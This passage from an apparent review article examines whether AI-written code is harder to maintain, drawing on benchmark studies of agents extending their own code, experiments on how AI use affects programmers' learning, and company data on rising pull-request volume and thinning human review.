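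Five coding systems, each run with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both attempts start from the same code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so luck probably doesn't explain the later gap. The gap grew to 14.0 points when Pan and colleagues also required the code to pass the tests for all earlier changes.

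They then separated the pairs by whether the agent's own code already failed an earlier test when the new task began:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

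Most of the disadvantage agents had when building on their own code came from code that was already failing. After Pan and colleagues removed tasks that the earlier code had already solved or that they could not check, agents starting from passing code did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, so a small disadvantage is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

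Not all of the failures came from bad code. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change, so the next task started without a feature that the developers' version had. In another 26%, the tests failed because names were missing or functions expected different inputs. The tests came from the developers' version or from short instructions, typically 24 words long, and an agent could easily choose another name, which might not matter to a real user. But even when the tests failed only because the code gave wrong results, the share of new tasks that agents solved was still 4.4 percentage points lower.

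The 1.9% figure is also a poor guide to how often agents would repair old faults in practice, because nobody told the agents that anything was broken and they couldn't see the tests that would have shown it. Developers normally add such tests to the project, where the next agent can run them.

### How one fault spread

The project python_unidiff shows how an undetected fault can spoil the next change. Its code reads diffs, which list the lines a change adds and removes. The agent was Claude Code running DeepSeek's model.

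The first task was to add a helper that reads a diff from a piece of text. The existing code expected a file, which supplies one line at a time, including the invisible character at the end of each line. The developers used Python's `StringIO`, which makes text behave like an open file. The agent used `splitlines()`, which looks equivalent but removes the line endings:

```python
from io import StringIO

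text = "first\nsecond\n"
list(StringIO(text))   # ['first\n', 'second\n']
text.splitlines()      # ['first', 'second']
```

The missing endings made the hidden tests fail, but the agent didn't know this and finished the task.

The second task was to let the main `PatchSet` class accept text directly. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it reused the earlier `splitlines()`, so the new feature failed for the same reason as the old one and the fault was now in two places.

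A person could easily make the first mistake and might also copy it later. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents likewise followed nearby code in leaving out security checks. A test with one real diff would have revealed the problem during the first task, when fixing it meant changing a single line.

### Do the two studies conflict?

CodeThread and SWE-Maintain seem to conflict on whether agent code that passes its tests is harder to build on. In CodeThread, all the agent code had passed the project's old tests, yet agents' success rate was 5.5 points lower when they built on it. In SWE-Maintain, code that passed the earlier tests had no measurable drawback.

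Differences in the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. SWE-Maintain's tests check the specific behavior each instruction asked for, and the agent can't see them, so an agent that passes has usually understood the request. CodeThread relies mostly on a project's existing tests, which an agent can normally run as it works. The agent can keep adjusting its code until those tests pass, but behavior they don't check may still differ from the original. The "disabled" option got through this way. If SWE-Maintain had contained a hidden test for the dialog box, Pan and colleagues would have counted the same code as already failing.

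SWE-Maintain also includes a case in which code that passed its tests caused failures later. The task was to make parse_crontab, a library that reads schedules for repeated jobs, work with Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The project's developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. The developers later added code that relied on `xrange` elsewhere in the file, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version, although the new task had nothing to do with `xrange`.

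The studies also select code in opposite ways. In SWE-Maintain, the comparison that shows no disadvantage includes only code from agents that had done well so far. The tasks in that group were also easier, which left less room for poor code to matter. Agents starting from the developers' code solved 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the tasks in the failing group.

CodeThread, by contrast, excludes some of the best agent code, because it drops a task from the comparison if the agent's new function happens to fix the bug that the follow-up task is about. Patel and colleagues write that a large majority of tasks remain after this step. But for GLM and MiniMax, the two models they ran on every task, the results include only 704 and 754 of the 1,377 tasks. Some of the missing tasks were excluded because the agent's functions failed the old tests, so the two kinds of exclusion may partly cancel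 out.

Project size could also matter, because in a larger project more other code is likely to depend on a function behaving exactly as it did before. The median project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' typical change affected 17 lines in one file. CodeThread's largest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change about five files per task in professional codebases.

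The two studies also tested different models. GPT-5 had no overall loss in CodeThread, so a different choice of models could have made the average loss much larger or smaller. SWE-Maintain used newer models, but neither study tested the strongest ones of late 2026.

The results are therefore compatible. Both suggest that wrong or altered behavior is the main problem for the next agent, and neither showed that complicated code was. Pan and colleagues compared the agents' earlier changes with the developers' on six properties, including size and complexity. None of the six predicted when an agent would fail on its own code after succeeding on the developers' code. A team that lets agents build on their own work would probably gain more from better tests than from tidier functions, at least over two or three changes.

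### Longer chains

Real projects go through hundreds of changes, so a small gap could grow. In SWE-Maintain, the gap on the new task was 4.0 points for the second change and 7.2 for the third.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested agents on chains of 5 to 15 large changes, with two to four hours for each. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, completing the whole chain in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 chains were not completed by any model. An agent could have an 18.5% completion rate even if its earlier code never made later steps harder. The average chain had about eight steps, and an agent with an 81% chance of success at each step would complete all eight at that rate (0.81⁸ = 0.185). Without a comparison on human-written code, we can't tell whether the low rate comes from difficult tasks or from code that had become hard to change.

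*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured the code itself as agents extended it. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other programming languages, more flexible patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that writes its first version only for Python will have to rewrite much of it. The instructions never mention later stages, and the agent sees no tests.

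The researchers track two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose one function has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 200. Ten smaller functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, for a mass of 20, or 200 together. Erosion is then 200/400 = 0.5.

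If an agent adds the next feature inside the large function, bringing it to 144 lines and a complexity of 30, the function's mass becomes 360 and erosion rises to 0.64. If the agent instead writes two new functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 0.44.

Agents usually did something closer to the first. Between the first and last stages, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's `main()` function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, instead of one helper for all of them.

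Human code in 473 open-source Python projects was less eroded and less verbose than the agents' code. Erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects over the sampled commits.

This comparison is somewhat biased against the agents. Each stage adds a substantial feature to a small, new program, while a single commit to an established project may change only a few lines, so erosion should rise faster per stage than per commit. The researchers also wrote many of the verbosity rules to catch patterns they had seen in agents' code, and may have missed wasteful patterns more common in human code.

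Newer models have improved on one measure more than the other. The table combines the human averages with results listed on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page by late November 2026. A program passes a stage only if it also passes every test from earlier stages.

| Author | Effort setting | Stages passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
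| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 473 human projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is now less verbose than the average human project, but all these models still put more of their code's complexity into large functions than people do. Opus 5.5 wrote much better-structured code at the higher effort setting, although it passed slightly fewer stages.

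The low pass rates reflect the strict scoring, in which one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-6 Astra passed 31.6% of the stages when only the new stage's tests counted, and 69.4% when only the tests of that stage's core features counted.

Orlanski and colleagues also told three models to avoid wasteful code or to plan first. The models' programs started out cleaner, but mostly deteriorated about as quickly as programs written without these instructions. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first and last stages when its instructions listed habits to avoid.

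It is less certain whether eroded code is harder to change. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but the programs had also grown, and an agent has to read more of a larger program however tidy it is. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain found no link between complexity and failure, though only over two or three changes. In the Cursor projects, He and colleagues did find that more complex code preceded slower work, and developers there had months to run into the consequences.

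Poor structure may also hurt people more than it hurts agents. An agent can reread all 240 lines of that `main()` function before every change, but a person changing how the program reads its options has to update fourteen similar branches and could easily miss one.

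## How much does developer skill matter, and does AI erode it?

How hard a program is to change depends on both the code and the people changing it. Critics of AI-written code often conflate three claims: that skilled developers get better code from AI, that using AI stops people from becoming skilled, and that people who already have the skill lose it. The evidence is strongest for the second claim and weakest for the third.

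### The program in its makers' heads

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) makes the best-known argument that a program is more than its code. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, held that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of the program, meaning a kind of working knowledge. Someone who has it can explain how each part of the program relates to the real activity it supports, justify why that part is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought nobody could write all of this down.

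In one of his examples, group A had written a compiler and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, long design notes and group A's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years its original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

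Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, but problems start when someone wants to change it. A vibe-coded program may never have been alive, because nobody understood the code when the model wrote it. This isn't true of all AI-written code, because the understanding Naur had in mind, which he called a theory, is largely about how a program handles events in the world. A developer who decides how a shop's program should treat duplicate customers, and checks that it does so, has an important part of that theory even if an agent wrote all the code.

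*Cognitive Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's idea to AI. Cognitive debt is the gap between how a system has developed and what its team understands about it. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria, describes a student team on a course she taught that, by week seven or eight, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, so the case is evidence that lost understanding can stop a project, but not that AI causes the loss.

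Some of Storey's readers objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering, which clear specifications, reviews and tests would prevent. In *Cognitive Debt Revisited*, Storey (2026) agrees in principle but argues that AI changes the incentives, because adding code now takes so little effort that a system can easily grow faster than its team can absorb.

### Inherited code

Most professionals already maintain code they did not write. Software engineer Sean Goedecke's *In defense of not understanding your codebase* argues that a partial understanding is the best anyone can do in large systems, and that Naur goes too far. CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) disputes Goedecke's claims that programmers can recover a lost theory and that they sometimes have to work without one.

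Naur wrote that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". But he then described such attempts as laborious and likely to produce a different theory from the original, which is a weaker claim and fits most programmers' experience better. Language models weaken the claim further by reducing the work involved. A model can read an unfamiliar project and explain in minutes what each part does, which might take a new employee days to work out.

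An AI model explaining code can't recover a reason that nobody had. If a model wrote code that matches a shop's customers by email address, it can later describe that rule, but not whether the shop wanted it. The reasons behind human code can also be lost when the developers who wrote it leave. And an explanation helps only people who ask for it and read it.

### Do people understand code they had a model write?

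Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java function alone and another with a chat model, and read the description of a third. They did not know that a test would follow. The experimenter then planted faults in the code, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more of the faults in the code they had written alone than in the code they had generated.

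That is a modest gap, and only 36% of participants reported understanding their own code better. Participants also produced the generated code in much less time. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task had a significantly worse understanding. Catching up took little effort because there was only one function to understand, but it could take much more in a system with thousands of functions.

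Coding agents seem to widen the gap. In the *(Im)Paired Programming* experiment (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

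The agent users finished sooner and their games met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their games without the agent, for example by adding a reset button. The agent users did little better, although they started from better programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who pasted in the instructions as a prompt, or accepted every edit automatically, tended to understand least. Agent users still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

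Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, studied a more extreme case, a university course in which 18 pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. In a survey, the students credited themselves with about half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code. Most said they could not explain the code to a colleague or modify it without the agent. Students who had read more of the generated code felt more ownership of it, but their sense of ownership had no clear connection with how much the project's records showed the agent had done.

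Nobody can carefully read 100,000 lines in a week, so the assignment made this outcome likely. Only three teams reached the target, and all three did so with generated code that their applications never used. The results are more useful as a warning against judging people by how much code they ship than as a measure of ordinary work with agents.

### When skill improves the result

On small, clear tasks, skill makes little difference to the result when people use AI agents. Balepur and colleagues gave their students a web programming quiz before they built a game with either a chatbot or an agent. A higher score predicted a better game among chatbot users, but not among agent users, because nearly all of them made good games. In both groups, the score still predicted how well students understood their code. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished game would miss this difference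 in understanding, which matters when something breaks.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarizes three field experiments at large companies in which less experienced developers also gained the most from a coding assistant, as measured by the number of tasks they completed. But that number measures speed and volume, not the quality of the code.

Skill should matter more when a request leaves important choices open. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a board game as a single class until the prompt included detailed design advice, and adding one sentence about security to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on secure code. Someone who doesn't know what good design or common vulnerabilities look like is unlikely to ask for good design or check for vulnerabilities.

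Skill also matters when the model is wrong. In an experiment Yao describes, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer than those who worked without it. Beginners may find it easier to give instructions than to check the results. In Pinto's survey, 61% of students believed they could write instructions that got an agent to do what they wanted, but only 36% believed they could judge whether its code was correct. Those students recognized the problem, but in the 2022 security experiment, people with an assistant were more likely to believe that their insecure code was safe.

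It is therefore plausible that experts get better code from AI, but most of the evidence is indirect. None of these studies included a direct test, which would give beginners and experienced developers the same agent and the same large project, and then compare the finished code.

### Learning a new library with AI

The most widely discussed experiment on learning is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week, most of them professional or freelance developers, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. None of the participants had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and they had up to 35 minutes to write two programs with it. One was a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and dealt with missing ones. Both groups had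 instructions and could search the web. The assistant, a chat window running GPT-4o, could see participants' code and write complete solutions to both tasks.

Afterwards, all the participants took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The AI group had finished the task in roughly 23 minutes instead of 25, but that difference was not significant.

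Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, summarized the result as a score "17% lower" with AI. The 17 is a difference in percentage points, and in relative terms the AI group scored about a quarter lower (17/67 = 0.25). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4 percentage points, so the published figures don't quite agree.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned how Trio works by resolving those errors themselves. If so, AI may make it harder to develop the skill people most need to supervise its code.

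How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted participants into six patterns:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
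| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People with the last three patterns scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have done well anyway. The 86% comes from just two people. The patterns are worth testing in further experiments, but they are weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning.

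### Does faster work make up for it?

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts as obvious that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but he disputes the conclusion about speed. He points out that about half of the AI group retyped some or all of the model's code by hand instead of pasting it. Without them, he writes, AI users were 25% faster. Retyping didn't improve their quiz scores, which were about the same as those of people who pasted.

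He also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much per task, which happens to be close to the ratio between the two groups' quiz scores, they need to complete a third more tasks to keep up (1/0.75 = 1.33). The AI group as a whole was fast enough to complete only about 9% more (25/23 = 1.09).

The true requirement is probably higher, because part of each score came from what participants already knew about Python or learned from the instructions. If they could have scored 30% without doing the tasks, the tasks added 20 points for the AI group and 37 for the others, so AI users would need nearly twice as many tasks to learn as much. Even that estimate assumes each new task teaches something new, but a developer who delegates ten Trio programs to AI may miss the same concept each time.

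Goedecke also complains that GPT-4o was an old model at the time of the experiment. This matters more for speed than for learning. GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely, so a stronger model would not have left participants with less to learn. With a current agent, they would probably have seen even fewer errors. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat window did. Balepur and his colleagues found results consistent with that, although they tested people's understanding of one program, not a lasting skill.

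The experiment has other limits. Participants were told to work as fast as possible, and they didn't need to know Trio for a job. They also took the quiz within minutes, so the result doesn't show what they would have remembered later.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students three beginners' exercises in C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, then tested what they remembered immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later. The ChatGPT group did better on the exercises (89% against 69%) but worse on both the immediate test (41% against 53%) and the delayed one (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap must have arisen while they were working. Some questions asked about details of the code the students had submitted, so the test measured memory of that code as well as programming knowledge. An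 earlier study of beginners learning Python, which Bergh and Vassar cite, found no significant effect on what students retained, even after a week.

The design of the tool may explain some of this variation. Yao describes a trial in high school mathematics in which ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

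### Ten thousand competitive programmers

These experiments lasted hours or days, but people learn to program over years. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Contest results determine each user's rating, as in chess. The site can't prevent people from using AI, so Yao also looked at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), whose finals are supervised and held without AI, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, which has similar rules.

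Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a practice pattern that AI use would probably produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure. Among active users who had not reached either supervised contest, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained less in rating. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain of 300. Users who had reached one of the contests showed no significant link between the pattern and rating gains.

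At the ICPC finals, the relationship was slightly positive for contestants who had entered competitive programming after Copilot's release. Their teams solved about 0.12 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8, for each standard deviation that a contestant was closer to the pattern. This result is based on 67 contestants and was only marginally significant on its own (p = 0.055).

Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to support their practice and others use it to replace practice, and that only the first group get through qualifying rounds without AI. This fits the results, but the evidence that the pattern reflects AI use is weak. The change in practice didn't clearly begin with the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. It was also larger on fairly hard problems than on easy ones, even though AI would have been most useful on the easy ones. And if AI was holding people back,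 ordinary users whose practice shifted toward the pattern should have gained less than those whose practice didn't, but they didn't measurably. The study is better evidence that any harm to serious learners was small on average than that AI caused that harm.

A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, suggests that experience affects who learns from AI. AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they had it. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't, but the junior lawyers showed no average gain. The juniors' scores were more often either poor or good, so AI may have helped some of them learn and simply done the work for the rest. Programmers could well differ in the same way, since someone who already knows what good work looks like can compare the model's version with their own.

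### Do experienced developers lose skill?

These experiments all measured what people learned or understood, not whether they lost an ability they already had. Even Yao uses "erosion" to mean skill that fails to develop. There is much less evidence on whether experienced developers lose skill, and the closest measurements come from other professions.

The clearest evidence that AI erodes skill comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a study by Budzyń and colleagues that Yao cites. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the same time could have contributed to the drop. Evidence in the other direction comes from a call center. When its AI assistant stopped working, employees who had been using it still handled chats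 faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues surveyed developers at Microsoft for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026). More than half had over ten years' experience. Of 331 respondents, 37% mainly described work that had previously been out of reach, and 45% mainly described doing familiar work faster. The researchers warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. They did not measure this prediction. The survey asked what people could newly do with AI, so the answers were unlikely to reveal any skills they had lost.

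Researchers could test for skill loss by giving experienced developers tasks to do without AI, then repeating the test after a year in which some used agents heavily and others didn't. Getting participants to follow the rules might be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second pilot despite a stricter warning.

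Goedecke thinks engineers are paid to deliver software and should use AI if it makes them much faster. But he suggests they may eventually have to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases to keep their skills, much as doctors take courses alongside their work. That would use up part of the time AI saves.

### Where will future experts come from?

Many experienced developers learned on simple tasks that agents now do well. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. They mostly used AI where they could check the result. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. They also felt that employers increasingly wanted judgment from beginners, while AI was making their own learning shallower. Thirteen interviews in one country can't show how common this is, but they suggest that not all beginners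 accept whatever a model writes.

Bastos and Ribeiro also suggest that AI may make a first job harder to get, because it can handle the scripts and small code cleanups that companies used to give juniors. They did not measure hiring, and companies can cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

If companies hire fewer beginners or fewer students choose computing, there could be a shortage of experienced developers in the 2030s, unless AI reduces the need for them or more people learn in other ways. Because that shortage would take years to appear, a recent fall in beginner hiring or computing enrolment could not explain the quality of software written so far.

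Beginners also need someone to teach them. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 mentors and administrators from Google Summer of Code, a program in which experienced open-source developers mentor newcomers, and read the mentors' private mailing list. AI helped newcomers get started and helped with first reviews of their code, but a good application or a working pull request no longer showed what a newcomer could do. One mentor selected an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the person didn't know how to use Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer.

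Mentors therefore spent more of their limited time checking people's work, and one organization left the program because it could no longer cope. Rules about whether a person or an AI wrote the code made this worse, because mentors found it almost impossible to tell. It worked better to require newcomers to understand their code, because mentors could enforce that by asking for an explanation, which is also a way of teaching.

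## Can review keep up, and do more failures reach users?

Code reviewers at companies, like open-source mentors, have more code to check than they have time for, because AI has made changes much faster to write but reading them still takes time.

### Total faults and faults per change

The number of faults that reach users depends on three things:

faults reaching users = changes × faults per change × share that escape review and testing

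Suppose a team doubles its output with AI:

| Situation | Changes per month | Faults per change | Share that escape | Faults reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0.2 | 10% | 2 |
| Twice as many changes | 200 | 0.2 | 10% | 4 |
| The same, with overworked reviewers | 200 | 0.2 | 20% | 8 |
| The same, with better code | 200 | 0.1 | 20% | 4 |

In the last row, each change has half as many faults as before AI, but users still encounter twice as many. Someone who examined individual changes would conclude that quality had improved, even though customers might well complain that it had fallen. Customers may not be worse off overall, because they may also be getting twice as many features.

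At some companies, the number of changes has grown far more than this. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to company figures quoted in Coelho's *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (2026). If changes increased twelvefold, a company would have to cut the product of the other two terms by 92% to keep the number of faults reaching users constant. Spotify's monthly changes more than doubled, and it responded by revising its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back faulty changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

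### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows the company's 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Its lead researcher also led the study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, but this time the team had internal records of who used AI and when.

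The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Developers who adopted AI and kept using it increased their pull requests by a factor of about 1.5 relative to colleagues in the same month. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

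Across the whole company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the company handed much of the reviewing to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
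| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests with human review fell from 89% to 68% while the total number roughly tripled, so the number without human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in the early period, about 11 had no human review. By the end, those 100 had become 310, and about 99 had no human review. The number people reviewed also more than doubled, from about 89 to about 211.

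Much of the extra human review was light. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether reviewers read the code carefully before approving it without comment or hardly looked at it. AI reviewers may catch faults that a tired person would miss, but the study did not measure how many they caught.

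AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think the delay came from overloaded reviewers rather than code that needed more repairs. The company later shortened its overall delays, mainly by letting more changes skip a substantive human review. Changes that did get one still took longer than before the surge.

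### Fewer reverts per change, more reverts in total

For a developer with the average AI use of April 2026, He and colleagues estimate 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. That works out to about 22% fewer reverts per pull request. For example, a developer who had 5 reverts among 100 pull requests would now have 7 among 180, so the share would fall from 5% to 3.9%.

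The size of these effects is uncertain. When the researchers compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, adopting AI no longer had a statistically significant effect on the number of reverts. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

However, the revert rate leaves out faults that developers repair with a new change, as in the librealsense project, and AI makes such repairs quicker to write. If developers now fix mistakes that they would once have reverted, the revert rate could fall while the code got worse. Bug-fix pull requests rose faster than anything else, to 2.6 times their earlier number, which works out to 44% more bug fixes per pull request (2.6/1.8 = 1.44).

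The extra fixes may also mean that developers finally had time for old bugs, which would be good news. The researchers didn't have the company's bug tracker, so they looked at what developers did in the week after merging a change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI-authored change than after another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check misses fixes made by colleagues and doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same code.

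None of these counts include faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security flaw or a badly placed tax rule. The study also counts pull requests that revert earlier changes but doesn't trace which change each one undid, so it can't show whether developers reverted AI-authored changes more often than others.

The company was also close to a best case. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and more than half of its repositories were probably fairly new, since their number had grown from about 500 to over 1,000 in two years. In repositories created before 2022, output rose by only about 12%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones.

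### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers don't seem to object to code just because AI wrote it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who had code review experience. Respondents were willing to review an AI-authored pull request if it was limited in scope and came with a reason that made sense for the project. They also wanted evidence beyond passing automated tests, a contributor who answered questions, and someone to take responsibility for the code after the merge.

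When these are missing, the reviewer has to work out why the change exists and whether it is safe. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can create this debt if the person submitting it hasn't worked those things out.

The survey's respondents said what they would do, which may differ from what they do when 20 pull requests are waiting. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with written human comments fell by almost half. Its reviewers may have had the same standards as the respondents but too little time to apply them.

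Studies of public projects suggest a similar strain. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. They also cite Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-authored pull requests received no review. When people did take part, they were often directing the agent rather than checking its work independently. That is a weaker safeguard, because someone who has told an agent what to build may share its mistaken assumptions.

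Maintainers can also protect their time by accepting fewer contributions. In 294 repositories studied by Afroz and colleagues, the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. That figure alone doesn't show whether review is keeping out poor contributions or maintainers are turning away good newcomers.

Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required a person to be involved.

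### How much of the extra code reaches users?

More code can cause more failures only if it reaches users, and much of it apparently doesn't. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records of AI use. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were probably using AI privately.

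The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

| Measure | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

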